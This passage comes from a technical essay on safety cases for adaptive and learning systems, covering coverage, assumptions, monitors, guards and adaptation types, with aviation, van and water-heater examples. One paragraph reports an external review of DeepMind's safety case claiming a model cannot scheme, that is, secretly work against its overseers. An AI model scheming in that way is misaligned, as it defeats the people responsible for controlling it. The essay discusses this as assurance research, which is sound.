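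They then work out which of these conditions matter to each network and translate them into what it perceives. The vertical network, for instance, doesn't need the absolute altitude, only the difference between the two aircraft. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network looks up to 60 seconds ahead. Two aircraft heading towards each other at full speed would close a gap of 10,000 feet in that time, which gives the limit for the altitude difference. Part of the resulting domain looks like this:

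| Condition | Permitted value |
|---|---|
| Type of the other aircraft | Airplane |
| Vertical speed of each aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute |
| Difference in altitude | −10,000 to 10,000 feet |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds |
| GPS error | None |

The full table also has columns for the sensor that supplies each value and for its distribution, meaning how often different values occur. EASA asks for distributions because a network's test results only apply to operation if the test data and operational data have the same distribution. Most of these entries are still blank because the developers need to collect the data first.

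The last two rows of the table give rather surprising values for pilot reaction time and GPS error. No human pilot reacts in zero seconds, so taken literally, the declared domain excludes every flight with a human at the controls. At the maximum closing speed, a five-second delay uses up more than 800 feet. Werner and colleagues follow earlier research on the reaction time, and they argue that GPS errors are usually small at these heights. Both values may be acceptable in a demonstration, but a safety case for real flights would need different ones, and the table makes this problem easy to find.

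A shorter description can hide such problems. MLEAP, a European research consortium, had described the domain of a comparable horizontal system with just six ranges for speeds, angles, distance and time. Werner and colleagues list 18 conditions for the horizontal network, including the type of aircraft. MLEAP left that condition out, so helicopters could enter the training data without anyone noticing a violation, and a safety monitor built from the six ranges wouldn't check for them either. The omission matters because aircraft that turn at different rates may need different advice. The list of 18 conditions may still be incomplete.

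### Conditions that nobody listed

In the format Werner and colleagues adapted from an automotive standard, developers assume that any condition they did not list has no effect on the system, and someone must later validate this assumption. The assumption is very broad because it covers everything the developers left out.

A coverage figure cannot show that a condition is missing from the list, because it is calculated only from the listed conditions. For example, the robot's trials cover all 720 pairs for its ten conditions. Then the city paints some sidewalk edges red, and the developers realise that edge colour should have been an eleventh condition, with four values. Adding it creates 160 new pairs, for a total of 880. All the old trials used grey edges, so they cover only 40 of the new pairs, and total coverage falls from 100% to 86%, even though the robot and its tests have not changed.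 The 100% figure was correct only for the original ten conditions.

In *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) call this kind of problem specification uncertainty. Developers need a sufficiently complete model of the operational domain before they can judge whether their training and test data are complete. Under the car industry's standard ISO 21448, they search for triggering conditions, which are situations that expose a weakness in the system. They can then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, and argue that the undiscovered triggering conditions are unlikely enough to accept. But the standard includes no guidance on setting a numerical limit for what remains. Burton and McDermid expect some triggering conditions to remain undiscovered in any complex system, particularly those that depend on complicated interactions between the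 system and its surroundings.

Later work has not closed the gap. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, traces the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments and combines several extensions to conventional methods. It claims only that these may help reduce the gaps. That caution seems right, because no one can calculate what fraction of the relevant conditions a list contains without already knowing which ones are missing.

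The University of York's *assurance deficits* guidance likewise accepts that some gaps in knowledge will always remain. For known gaps, it suggests changing the design, restricting operation or gathering more information. The robot's developers could keep it away from streets with red edges, or run new trials there, but only if they know about the paint. A robot that stops whenever it can't identify the edge might also cope with colours nobody has thought of, as long as it doesn't confidently mistake them for something else.

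## Why would a renewed safety case show either, and where does the inference fail?

Rushby's line of logic, in which a claim C follows from a system S and its assumptions, suggests how renewed safety cases could show both determinism and coverage. If the developers write a new case for each version v of the system, they end up with a series of such lines:

Aᵥ, Sᵥ ⊢ Cᵥ for v = 1, 2, 3, …

An assessor can compare the safety cases for successive versions of a system. A claim that follows from every case describes behaviour that has stayed fixed so far. This is a limited form of invariance because it applies only to existing versions. A version's declared coverage is the set of situations in which all its assumptions hold.

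Safety cases for different versions can support a common claim even when their stated claims differ. Suppose version 1 of the delivery robot stops within 1 metre of losing sight of the sidewalk's edge, and version 2 within 1.5 metres. A robot that stops within 1 metre also stops within 1.5, so the weaker claim has held for both. The claim that holds across versions will often be weaker than the strongest claim made for any one of them.

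### Coverage over time is an intersection

Suppose the developers of a driverless van have evidence that version 1 stops for pedestrians on dry roads, by day and by night. They retrain the van for rain and test version 2 on dry and wet roads, but only by day.

| Situation | Version 1 | Version 2 | Covered throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, day | Supported | Supported | Yes |
| Dry road, night | Supported | Not supported | No |
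| Wet road, day | Not supported | Supported | No |
| Wet road, night | Not supported | Not supported | No |

Someone who merged the two cases would count three situations as covered, because each has support from one version or the other. But no van runs both versions at once. On a dry night version 2 is driving, and the night trials tested version 1. If Dᵥ is the set of situations that version v's case covers, then the set covered throughout is the intersection:

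D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₙ

Here it contains only dry roads by day.

A dispatcher who sends out a van this afternoon needs only the coverage of version 2, which includes wet roads. The intersection of the two versions' coverage matters to people whose plans outlast an update, such as a hospital that arranges night deliveries for the next two years. The hospital's plan had support under version 1 but lost it with the update, because nobody has shown that version 2 drives well at night, although it may.

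Adding a version can never enlarge the intersection, so the intersection may shrink over the years even while the current version's coverage grows. Developers can prevent this by releasing a new version only if its evidence covers everything the previous version's evidence covered. For the van, they would have to repeat the night trials or argue that retraining for rain could not have affected driving at night. That argument is hard to make for a neural network because retraining can change any of its weights.

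The comparison also fails if a term changes meaning between the two cases. Suppose "dry" means no rain for an hour in the first case and no standing water in the second. A road still damp from a shower ten minutes ago would then appear to be covered in both cases, although the evidence for version 1 never included it.

### From past versions to the next one

Even a complete series of safety cases shows only that a claim has held in versions 1 to n, and it may not hold in version n + 1.

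A clean record is weaker support than people tend to think, even for a system that never changes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and the testers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50–50. A simple way to arrive at this figure is to count separate uses instead of hours and to treat every possible failure probability as equally likely at the start. After n successes, the chance of n more is then:

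(n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1)

For 1,000 successes, this is 1,001 ÷ 2,001, or just over 50%. To support aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours by testing alone, engineers would need around a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

Engineers can justify longer operation from the same amount of testing if they also examine how the system works. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, this examination leaves them 95% confident that the system has no faults, and n hours without failure then support about another 10n. A manufacturer could therefore test for 10,000 hours, operate a small fleet for 100,000 hours in the first year, and use that year's experience to justify the next. They add that this reasoning requires the future to resemble the past, so developers have to deal with software updates, among other things. With an adaptive system, this is most of the problem, because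 after each change somebody has to decide how many of the earlier hours still count.

Counting versions instead of hours doesn't help much. By the same kind of calculation, five good versions in a row give the sixth a six in seven chance of being good, or about 86%, which is far too low for anything dangerous. Even that figure depends on treating the versions as random draws from one population, but developers often change a system to make it do something new.

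A claim about future versions therefore needs either a proof that covers every configuration the system may adopt or a limit on what the system may become. The proof about the oven's heater was of the former kind, since it held for every permitted gain. In the slides for his 2009 talk on adaptive systems, Rushby recommends something similar for a controller that adapts all the time. Its designers could prove that it is safe for any values of the learned parameters, so that learning affects only how well it performs. (The techniques for such proofs come later, with the evidence about the changed system.)

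A limit can be a mechanism that keeps the parameters in range, or a rule that no new version goes into service until its own safety case is complete. Such a rule doesn't predict whether version n + 1 will satisfy the claim, and it is no use for a controller that changes itself in flight.

### How Rushby found the missing assumptions

Declared coverage ends where an assumption stops holding, so developers who miss an assumption will put that limit in the wrong place. Rushby shows how a proof tool can help find assumptions, using the example of a self-checking pair, in which two computers do the same calculation and compare their results.

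He based the example loosely on the fuel computers of the Airbus A340-600. In February 2005, two engines on one of these aircraft lost power near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London. The crew found some tanks critically low on fuel and landed at Amsterdam. According to Rushby's slides, the aircraft had two fuel computers, each built around a self-checking pair, and the "healthiest" of the two was supposed to send commands over the data bus. Both had fault indications. The one the system selected as healthier could not use the bus, and the backups did not take over because the computers had not both reported failure. The design had evidently assumed that the healthier computer could send its commands.

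Rushby's model covers only the comparison between the two computers, not the fuel system. Each computer receives sensor data, applies a control law and outputs a command. In any cycle it may work correctly, or a hardware fault may make it output any wrong value. A checker passes on the command from computer 1, compares it with the one from computer 2, and raises a permanent alarm if they differ. Rushby did not specify the control law, so the results hold for any law that both computers share.

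He then gave the model to a model checker, a program that searches the possible behaviours of a system for one that violates a claim. The checker can also try to prove the claim for runs of any length by induction, that is, by showing that the claim holds at the start and that no later step can break it.

The initial claim was that the alarm goes off whenever either computer is in error. The tool took 0.05 seconds to find a counterexample, in which both computers failed and output the same wrong value. When Rushby limited the claim to cases where exactly one computer is in error, the proof succeeded. To cover the case of two errors, he added the assumption that if both computers are faulty, their outputs differ.

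The tool also caught a mistake in one of the claims. Rushby had written that if the alarm is on, one of the computers is in error. But once triggered, the alarm stays on, while the error may disappear a moment later. He reworded the claim so that it applied to the moment when the alarm is triggered.

The argument now looked complete, but the model still gave both computers identical sensor data without including any hardware to distribute it. In a real aircraft, that hardware can fail in ways that give the computers different data. A weak voltage, for example, may lie between the levels for 0 and 1, so that one computer reads it as 0 and the other as 1. When Rushby added a distributor that could send any value to either computer, the proof failed again, because the computers could receive different inputs and an error could then make their outputs match. He therefore added the assumption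 that if the inputs differ, the outputs differ.

Rushby then tried to prove the important claim, that unless the alarm goes off, the command is the one a perfect computer would have sent. This failed too, because the distributor could send the same wrong value to both computers. The proof succeeded once he also assumed that whenever both computers receive the same input, that input is correct.

The proof needs all three assumptions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the control law doubles its input and the sensor reads 5, so the correct command is 10.

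| What goes wrong | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | The assumption that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both computers make the same error | Receives 5, outputs 12 | Receives 5, outputs 12 | If both are faulty, their outputs differ |
| The inputs differ and computer 1 makes an error | Receives 5, outputs 12 | Receives 6, outputs 12 | If the inputs differ, the outputs differ |
| Both computers receive the same wrong input | Receives 6, outputs 12 | Receives 6, outputs 12 | If the inputs are the same, they are correct |

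In every row the outputs match, so there is no alarm, and the aircraft acts on 12 instead of 10. Each row violates only the assumption beside it, so dropping any one assumption allows an undetected failure. The successful proof shows that, within the model, the three assumptions together are enough to rule out such failures.

Each failed proof gave Rushby a specific situation just outside coverage, which is much more useful than a general warning that something may be missing. The engineers can then look for causes that might affect both computers, estimate how often two independent errors would coincide, have the checker compare the inputs as well as the outputs, and study how the distributor fails.

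However, two of the three assumptions emerged only after Rushby thought of adding the distributor. The model contains no power supply, so checking it could not have revealed that a shared power supply could disturb both computers in the same way. Rushby says that the safety case must address such physical causes separately. A model checker can find missing assumptions about things in the model, but like a coverage figure, it misses anything that nobody included.

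The self-checking pair is also not adaptive. Its computers have no memory, and Rushby left an explicitly adaptive system to future work. If the two computers learned separately, their control laws would diverge and the checker would raise alarms when neither was faulty. If they learned in step, the comparison could presumably still work, but it would only show that the aircraft is following the learned law, not that the law is safe.

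### Does the case only restate its assumptions?

A proof can't establish more than its premises contain, so in the worst case a renewed safety case just moves the difficulty from the claim to the assumptions. If the developers of the van assume that version 2 recognises pedestrians as well as version 1 did, they can "prove" that it is as good at stopping for them without having learned anything about version 2.

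Rushby answers that engineers can work on an assumption once someone has written it down. They can look for evidence that it is true, and work out when it would be false and what would happen then. They can also monitor some assumptions during operation, though he concedes in his slides that not all of them are easy to sense. His answer is good when the assumptions are easier to check than the claim. This is true of the self-checking pair, because finding out how a distributor fails is much easier than testing every possible fault in two computers. An assessor of a renewed case could ask whether each new assumption is easier to check than the claim, and reject any that only restates the claim.

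### Plausible but wrong

A large safety case can seem convincing and still contain a mistake in its reasoning. Rushby accepts this objection and suggests in his slides that the soundness of the argument may be the weakest part of a safety case. He notes that John Knight of the University of Virginia had found flaws in several example cases. A prescriptive standard like DO-178B at least sets a minimum level of quality, but nobody had a comparable way to assess an argument.

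A flaw would be especially serious in the arrangement that Rushby himself proposes, in which a monitor derived from the safety case switches an aircraft to adaptive control when an assumption fails. Part of the risk is that the monitor switches when it shouldn't. Rushby's limit on this part is:

(1 − f) × c × p

Here f is the share of flights that need adaptive control, c is the cost of switching unnecessarily, and p is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect. Very few flights need adaptive control, so 1 − f is close to 1. Since c is presumably large, p has to be very small. Rushby thinks the most likely source of imperfection is a flawed safety case, which would lead to a monitor that works correctly but checks the wrong things.

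His remedy is to have tools check as much of the reasoning as they can. Some advocates of safety cases prefer the approach of philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who was more interested in how people justify conclusions than in strict logical deduction. They point out, correctly, that safety arguments always involve judgement about things that are partly unknown, but the deductive parts should still be checked.

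Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in the whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Researchers who propose these techniques usually offer an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, and seldom run a controlled experiment or compare the results with historical cases.

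### Authors who want the answer to be yes

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. Leveson, a professor at MIT, argues in her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that this bias undermines safety cases in particular. She says that people who set out to prove a system is safe will concentrate on whatever supports that, and that they can always produce an argument and evidence for its safety, whether or not it is safe. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety.

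Leveson's main example is the Nimrod, an aircraft lost to a fire that its crew could not reach. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review of the accident, said the fire started when fuel leaked onto hot pipes. Leveson says the investigation blamed the loss primarily on the use of safety cases. But *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes the review as calling the Nimrod's safety case "riddled with errors" and concluding that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the case with proper skill and care. That criticizes one very bad safety case and implies that a good one would have saved the crew. Still, Leveson can fairly reply that a method should not depend on its users being unusually careful.

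Leveson's alternative is a required process. In 2014, on a system safety mailing list, she argued in a thread about a New York Times article that people who have to follow a specific process aren't subject to confirmation bias in this way, because they don't choose what to tell the regulator. Ladkin asked in the same thread why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation don't suffer badly from it. Neither offered data in this exchange. A fixed process leaves less room for selection, but somebody still has to choose the test cases and interpret the results. There is also no agreed process for a controller that learns in flight.

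Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, agree that confirmation bias is a real risk but reject some other criticisms. For example, critics sometimes assume that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, which is not always true. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

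Hawkins's reply is to make the authors argue against themselves. Each time they add a level to the argument, they have to list ways in which it could be wrong before they continue. For each challenge, they can:

- rebut it;
- change the system or the argument;
- add an argument for why the reader can be confident in the disputed point;
- add an argument about how people will operate the system;
- monitor for it once the system is in use.

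He demonstrates this on a simplified safety case for an insulin pump. One challenge is that the list of hazards is incomplete, and experience confirms it, because some patients had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps. The revised case includes the missing hazard and a plan to monitor for others. Another challenge is that someone might modify the pump and make it unsafe. Tests rebut this by showing that nobody can credibly modify the pump after it leaves the factory. The developers of an adaptive system couldn't give that answer, because their product is supposed to change. They would have to keep the challenge open and return to it with every version.

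Authors may also be too lenient with their own safety cases, so Hawkins adds an independent review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a recent example. In that case, Google DeepMind argues that an AI model is incapable of scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of it. The outside reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision rather than for research, and they looked for counter-examples and built counter-cases. They found that the top-level claim was not specific enough and that the test results supported it only weakly. The tests measured the model's behaviour in particular tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked dangerous abilities, which left a gap between declared and evidenced coverage.

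No one has shown whether regulators would do better without safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that good evidence is lacking for most other safety activities too. They think it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances. They sketch a study that would compare a structured safety case with a plain list of hazards and with the documents that DO-178C requires, counting safety incidents over five years. They suggest that a clearer, more rigorous argument might make little difference for ordinary wheel-braking software, but might reduce incidents for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, safety cases would be most worth the effort for adaptive systems. But the study is only a proposal, and it would be expensive to run.

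### Components that nobody understands

Bloomfield and Rushby raise a more fundamental difficulty. Testing can't provide enough confidence for very dangerous systems, as the figure of 115,000 years shows, so engineers have to get the rest from understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible at present for machine learning, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment, from a limited set of examples, and its inner workings are too opaque to give good reason to believe that few faults remain. They also regard proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative.

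If they are right, a safety case in which S is a neural network will rarely support a strong claim, however often the developers renew it. Running two copies of the network as a self-checking pair doesn't help either. The pair detects hardware faults, but if the network misreads red sidewalk edges, both copies will make the same mistake and the checker will find that they agree.

Their solution is to trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that can catch its mistakes. Engineers can build and check some of these guards by conventional methods. S then consists of the network and its guards, and the proof relies mainly on the guards. This is useful for a system that changes. If a guard limits the van's speed whatever the network commands, the developers can retrain the network every week and the claim about the speed limit still holds,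 as long as the retraining cannot affect the guard.

Other researchers rely more on the network itself, through careful training, built-in restrictions and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between the two approaches and accept that many systems will need both, because guards often have to perceive the world too. A simple distance sensor may be enough to stop the van before it hits a wall, but a guard that has to recognise a pedestrian about to step into the road will probably need machine learning of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guarding such a guard with a series of simpler ones, ending with a component that engineers fully understand. That last component can only enforce claims about what it can sense, so developers might be able to guarantee the van's maximum speed through every update without a comparable guarantee that it will notice the pedestrian.

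## What must the case show for each kind of adaptation?

If a simple guard limits a van's speed, the developers can retrain the van's network without proving again that the van obeys the limit. They have much more to prove if safety depends on the network itself. Diemert and Weber use this difference to classify adaptations into four types, numbered 0 to III, based on what an adaptation can affect and how much the developers know about it before the system goes into service.

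Each adaptation has its own type, so one system can have adaptations of several types. A delivery robot might adapt its voice control to the local accent, which is unlikely to endanger anyone, and its driving to the weather, which could endanger people. The developers have to classify every adaptation the robot can make, including those that look harmless.

### The water heater

Diemert and Weber illustrate all four types with a heater that warms flowing water to a temperature an operator chooses. The incoming water varies in temperature and flow rate. The hazard is that the outflowing water exceeds 90 °C for more than 2 seconds.

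A PID controller, a common kind of feedback controller, sets the heating power. If e is the number of degrees by which the water is too cold, then:

power = Kp × e + Ki × (e added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

A managing system adapts the heater by changing the controller's gains, Kp, Ki and Kd. These set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, the error that has built up, and how fast the error is changing. When the operator raises the target temperature, the water should reach it in less than 60 seconds. Large gains help with that, but they can also make the water overshoot the target.

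### The four types

A Type 0 adaptation cannot affect the system's safety functions. Changing the heater's gains could qualify if a separate safety monitor measured the temperature of the outflowing water and, above 90 °C, closed a valve and cut the power within 2 seconds. The developers would have to argue once, before deployment, that changing the gains cannot interfere with the monitor and that the monitor reliably detects and stops overheated water. The robot's voice control would also qualify if it ran on its own computer and network, with no connection to the controls that move the robot.

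Type I adaptations can affect safety, but the developers have defined every option in advance and shown that each is safe throughout the operational domain. In the example, the heater has ten preset groups of gains, and analysis and simulation have shown that none of them leads to the hazard. The safety case must also show that the managing system uses only these ten groups and switches between them safely.

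That last obligation is easy to overlook. Suppose the water is at its target temperature and the accumulated error is 200. With Ki = 0.1 the heater runs at 20% power, and with Ki = 0.4 it would run at 80%. Each setting may be safe if the heater uses it from the start, but a sudden change from 0.1 to 0.4 would quadruple the power when the water is already hot enough. The developers could avoid this by rescaling the accumulated error when the setting changes.

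The number of options can be infinite, as long as the developers show that all of them are safe. A proof that covers a whole range of gains, like the one for the oven, would be enough. Type I adaptation can also involve learning. The heater could learn which of its ten settings works best, and a bad choice would only make it slow or unreliable.

In Type II, the options are again known in advance, but some are safe only under extra conditions. The heater starts with option 1, a cautious setting that is safe for a wide range of incoming water. Option 9 has large gains and is meant for fast-flowing water below 2 °C. In a cold northern town, the managing system measures the incoming water for an extended period and checks statistically that it is consistently cold and fast-flowing. It then switches to option 9 and adds the new conditions to the safety case, with the measurements as evidence.

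An invented example shows why the conditions matter. Warming a litre of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 kilojoules. If a setting briefly applies 84 kilowatts to water flowing at half a litre per second, the water warms by 40 °C, so water that enters at 2 °C leaves at 42 °C. If the flow drops to a fifth of a litre per second, the same power would warm the water by 100 °C. Water that enters at 20 °C would then exceed the limit unless the controller cut the power in time.

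A Type II safety case therefore needs continuing evidence that current conditions meet the restrictions, and an argument about what happens if they stop meeting them. Diemert and Weber give two versions of this argument. In their text, developers may argue either that violations are handled safely or that they are rare enough to accept. In their summary table, the second option is instead that violations are impossible. This stricter version would be very hard to meet without a safe response, since nobody can guarantee that a town's water will stay below 2 °C.

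When the water warms, the heater would naturally go back to option 1, but this would loosen the restrictions on the operational domain, and Diemert and Weber also require each Type II adaptation to tighten them. One solution is to treat the return as a Type I adaptation, provided that option 1 is safe throughout the original domain. They don't discuss this, but a real heater would need some such provision before the water warms in summer.

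Type III adaptations produce options that nobody has examined in advance. In this version of the heater, a neural network replaces the PID controller, and the managing system can change the network's weights and number of layers. Before installing a new network, the managing system runs simulations designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. If the network passes, the managing system installs it and adds the results to the safety case.

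Before deployment, the developers have to argue that:

- the managing system carries out each change safely;
- the evidence available at that point makes the adaptation reasonably safe;
- the procedure for assessing new networks is suitable, even if it has limitations;
- the managing system will not install a network that fails the assessment;
- it detects and responds to changes in its safety performance indicators.

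During operation, the managing system must add the results of each assessment and current indicator data to the case. One indicator for the heater is how long the water stays above 85.5 °C, which is within 5% of the limit. If this time exceeds, say, 60 seconds in an hour, the heater takes a fail-safe action and resets the controller's configuration.

The weak point is the assessment. Suppose, in another invented example, that a network overheats the water in one situation out of 500, and the managing system tests it in 1,000 situations drawn at random. The chance that the tests miss the fault is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. If the managing system tries ten such networks, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 77%. A fixed set of simulations could be worse, because the learning process might produce networks that do well in exactly those simulations.

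The table below compares the types of adaptation. The last two columns are an interpretation, since Diemert and Weber do not discuss determinism or coverage in these terms.

| Type | What the developers must argue | Does the case change in operation? | What is invariant | What happens to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adaptation cannot interfere with the safety functions | No | The behaviour of the safety functions, such as the heater's cut-off | It stays the same, but only for the hazards those functions address |
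| I | The system uses only preset options, each is safe in the whole domain, and switching is safe | No | The safety limit, under every option | It stays the same |
| II | As for Type I, but each option is safe only under stated conditions; present conditions meet them, and violations are dealt with | Yes | The list of options and the conditions attached to each; the safety limit holds only while those conditions do | It narrows with each adaptation |
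| III | The system assesses each new option suitably, rejects unsafe ones, changes over safely and responds to its indicators | Yes | The procedure for accepting a new option, but not necessarily the resulting behaviour | Declared coverage may stay the same, while the evidence has to be gathered again for each option |

In Types 0 and I, the safety case does not need renewing after each adaptation because the developers have already dealt with every adaptation. Renewal matters most in Type III, where the case can establish the least in advance. The case can show that every network in service passed the simulations, but this is a much weaker invariant than one stating that the temperature never exceeds 90 °C for more than 2 seconds.

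Diemert and Weber have tried the classification only on the water heater, and they call this "clearly insufficient" as validation. They accept that some adaptations may fit none of the types. They say they would probably recommend a safety monitor for a real heater of this kind, and that the other types are for systems where an independent monitor is not feasible.

### What a safety monitor has to get right

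The heater's monitor does for temperature what the van's guard does for speed. If T is the temperature of the outflowing water, x stands for the controller's inputs and θ for its learned parameters, the heating power becomes:

power = 0 if T > 90 °C, and f(x, θ) otherwise

The first half of this rule does not contain θ, so a proof about that half holds whatever the network learns. The proof also holds if developers retrain the network offline, although Diemert and Weber's types concern systems that change themselves.

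The proof assumes that θ cannot influence the outcome in any other way. If the monitor shares a processor with the network, a larger network might delay the monitor's calculations. If they share a power supply, one fault could disable both. If they share a thermometer and it sticks at 60 °C, the network would apply more heat while the monitor detected nothing wrong.

The monitor also has to act in time. Suppose it needs 0.7 seconds to measure the temperature and rule out a momentary error, and the valve needs 1.5 seconds to close. The total, 2.2 seconds, is too long. The designers could make the monitor act at 85 °C instead of 90 °C. If the water can warm by at most 10 °C per second, it takes at least half a second to get from 85 °C to 90 °C, so the valve closes no more than 1.7 seconds after the water passes the limit. This relies on the maximum rate of warming, so the developers have to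 redo the calculation if someone later fits a more powerful heating element.

With the lower threshold, the heater can no longer supply water at 87 °C, even though that is within the safety limit. A badly tuned network would also trip the monitor often and leave people without hot water. The monitor supports only the claim its designers had in mind, so it would still allow water at 80 °C, which can scald someone badly.

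### Safe AI or safe use of AI

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of the Institute for Energy Technology in Norway, argue that developers should look for arrangements like this before they try to prove that the AI itself is safe. They point out that making AI safe usually means restricting what it can learn or do, which reduces the benefit of using it. If something else ensures safety, bad behaviour by the AI becomes mostly a reliability problem, which usually requires less rigorous evidence.

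There are at least two ways to add AI to a system that already works. The first is for plants with an independent safety function, such as nuclear power plants. The developers keep the old controller and add the AI and a monitor, which selects either the AI or the old controller to run the plant in each control cycle. To keep the plant running reliably, the monitor switches to the old controller before the AI can trigger the safety function and cause an unnecessary shutdown. The safety case needs one new argument, that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function. Because this argument doesn't depend on how the AI works, the AI can keep learning in operation.

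The other system has no independent safety function, so the old controller has been responsible for safety all along. After the upgrade, the monitor and the old controller have to ensure safety together, and the developers must support three claims:

1. The monitor detects when the system leaves defined bounds, and it transfers control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can then keep the system out of an unsafe state.
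3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail at this.

For the first two claims, Winther and Fredriksen suggest control barrier functions, a method from control theory. The designers choose a quantity h that is positive while the system is safe and falls to zero at the limit. For the water heater, h could be 90 − T. They then require that h never shrinks faster than in proportion to its own size:

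rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

With a = 0.5 per second, the water may warm by up to 5 °C per second at 80 °C, by 1 °C per second at 88 °C, and not at all at 90 °C. As long as the controller can satisfy this rule, the temperature cannot cross the limit. The monitor can leave the AI in control while it satisfies the rule and switch to the old controller when the AI is about to break it.

Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that whether this works depends on how fast the process changes. A large tank of water warms slowly enough for a monitor to observe the AI's effect before intervening. In a faster process, the system may become unsafe before the old controller can take over. A monitor can instead check each command before it takes effect, but then it also rejects commands that are better than those its rules allow.

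The old controller's years of safe operation are evidence about situations that it got into by itself. After the upgrade, it will take over in situations that the AI has created, close to the limit. The old evidence may not cover these situations, which are when the old controller is most needed. Winther and Fredriksen rightly say that the developers have to show it remains safe in this new role.

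Winther and Fredriksen's argument is convincing for plants with a clear physical limit, but it is harder to apply to one of their own examples. They argue that a car could do without AI for lane assistance if it followed a cable buried in the road, and for collision avoidance if it used radar or lidar with simple rules. The cable would work only on roads that had one, and simple rules may not be enough to predict that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. They concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, and give autonomous driving as an example.

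### Adaptive control for emergencies

Monitors are also less useful when there is no safe state to switch to. A water heater can turn itself off, but an aircraft with a damaged wing has to keep flying, and its conventional controller may be unable to fly it. Rushby therefore considers the opposite arrangement, in which the conventional controller normally flies the aircraft and an adaptive one takes over when the conventional one can no longer control it.

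Rushby distinguishes between full-time and part-time adaptation. Full-time adaptation calls for a proof that covers all values of the learned parameters. A certifier might accept less for a part-time controller that takes over only if the aircraft would otherwise be lost, because even a doubtful controller could be better than none. But the certifier would have "extreme concern" about whatever activates that controller. Rushby expects designers of passenger aircraft to prefer part-time adaptation for safety-critical functions, because a full-time system would be so hard to certify.

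Rushby thinks the obvious trigger for adaptive control, a check on whether the conventional software still meets its requirements, would rarely detect an emergency. Software requirements describe what individual components do, and developers working under DO-178B are already good at meeting them. The components can therefore all work as specified while the aircraft as a whole is in trouble. In the fuel emergency on the Airbus A340, for example, the engines ran short of fuel although the rules for choosing between the fuel computers had been followed.

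This is why Rushby wants the monitor to check the assumptions in the safety case. Suppose the case for the conventional controller assumes that the aircraft rolls left within half a second of being commanded to. A monitor can compare commands with the aircraft's movement, and if the aircraft stops responding, the safety case no longer supports conventional control. If the safety case is sound and complete, switching on this basis should happen only in exceptional circumstances. Because the assumptions can be written as formal statements, software tools can often generate the monitor from them.

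*How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008), the slides for an earlier talk, also lists plans for a monitor that warns when the system encounters situations outside those in its tests. Such a monitor would detect when the system leaves the conditions covered by test evidence, whereas monitoring assumptions detects when it leaves the conditions declared in the safety case. The two could give different warnings, because an aircraft may satisfy every assumption in its safety case and still be in a situation that nobody has tested.

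### How good the monitor has to be

Since such a monitor can be small and simple, Rushby suggests developers might be able to claim it is "possibly perfect". A perfect system never fails. A 0.999 probability of perfection means that out of 1,000 systems developed in the same way, about one would ever fail, whereas a reliability of 0.999 means that a single system fails about once in every 1,000 uses.

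The distinction makes some probabilities easier to combine. If two ordinary components each fail once in 1,000 uses, they might both fail on the same difficult inputs, so multiplying the two figures could be far too optimistic. But whether a monitor is perfect doesn't vary from one use to the next. Rushby reports that he and Bev Littlewood, of City University in London, showed that this makes it valid to multiply the probabilities in suitable designs. A component that is 0.999 reliable and another with a 0.999 probability of perfection can together be 0.999999 reliable.

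This holds if the two probabilities are known, but in practice assessors have to estimate them. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address the remaining difficulty that an assessor's beliefs about the two are not independent. For example, an assessor who learns that a company tested one component carelessly will probably doubt the other too.

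Rushby's limit on the risk from unwanted switching is one part of a longer formula, which also includes missed switches:

risk ≤ f × c₁ × (C + PA₁ × PB₁) + (1 − f) × c₂ × PB₂

As before, f is the share of flights that need adaptive control. The c and p of the shorter version are now c₂, the cost of an unwanted switch, and PB₂, the probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that can cause one. The other symbols are new:

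- c₁ is the cost of not switching to adaptive control when the flight needs it.
- C is the probability that a shared cause defeats both the main system and the monitor.
- PA₁ is the probability that the main system fails to deal with the emergency.
- PB₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that can make it miss an emergency.

Rushby's slides do not define C, PA₁ or PB₁, so the meanings given here are the natural ones for a two-channel system. The first term is the risk from missed switches, and the second is the risk from unwanted ones.

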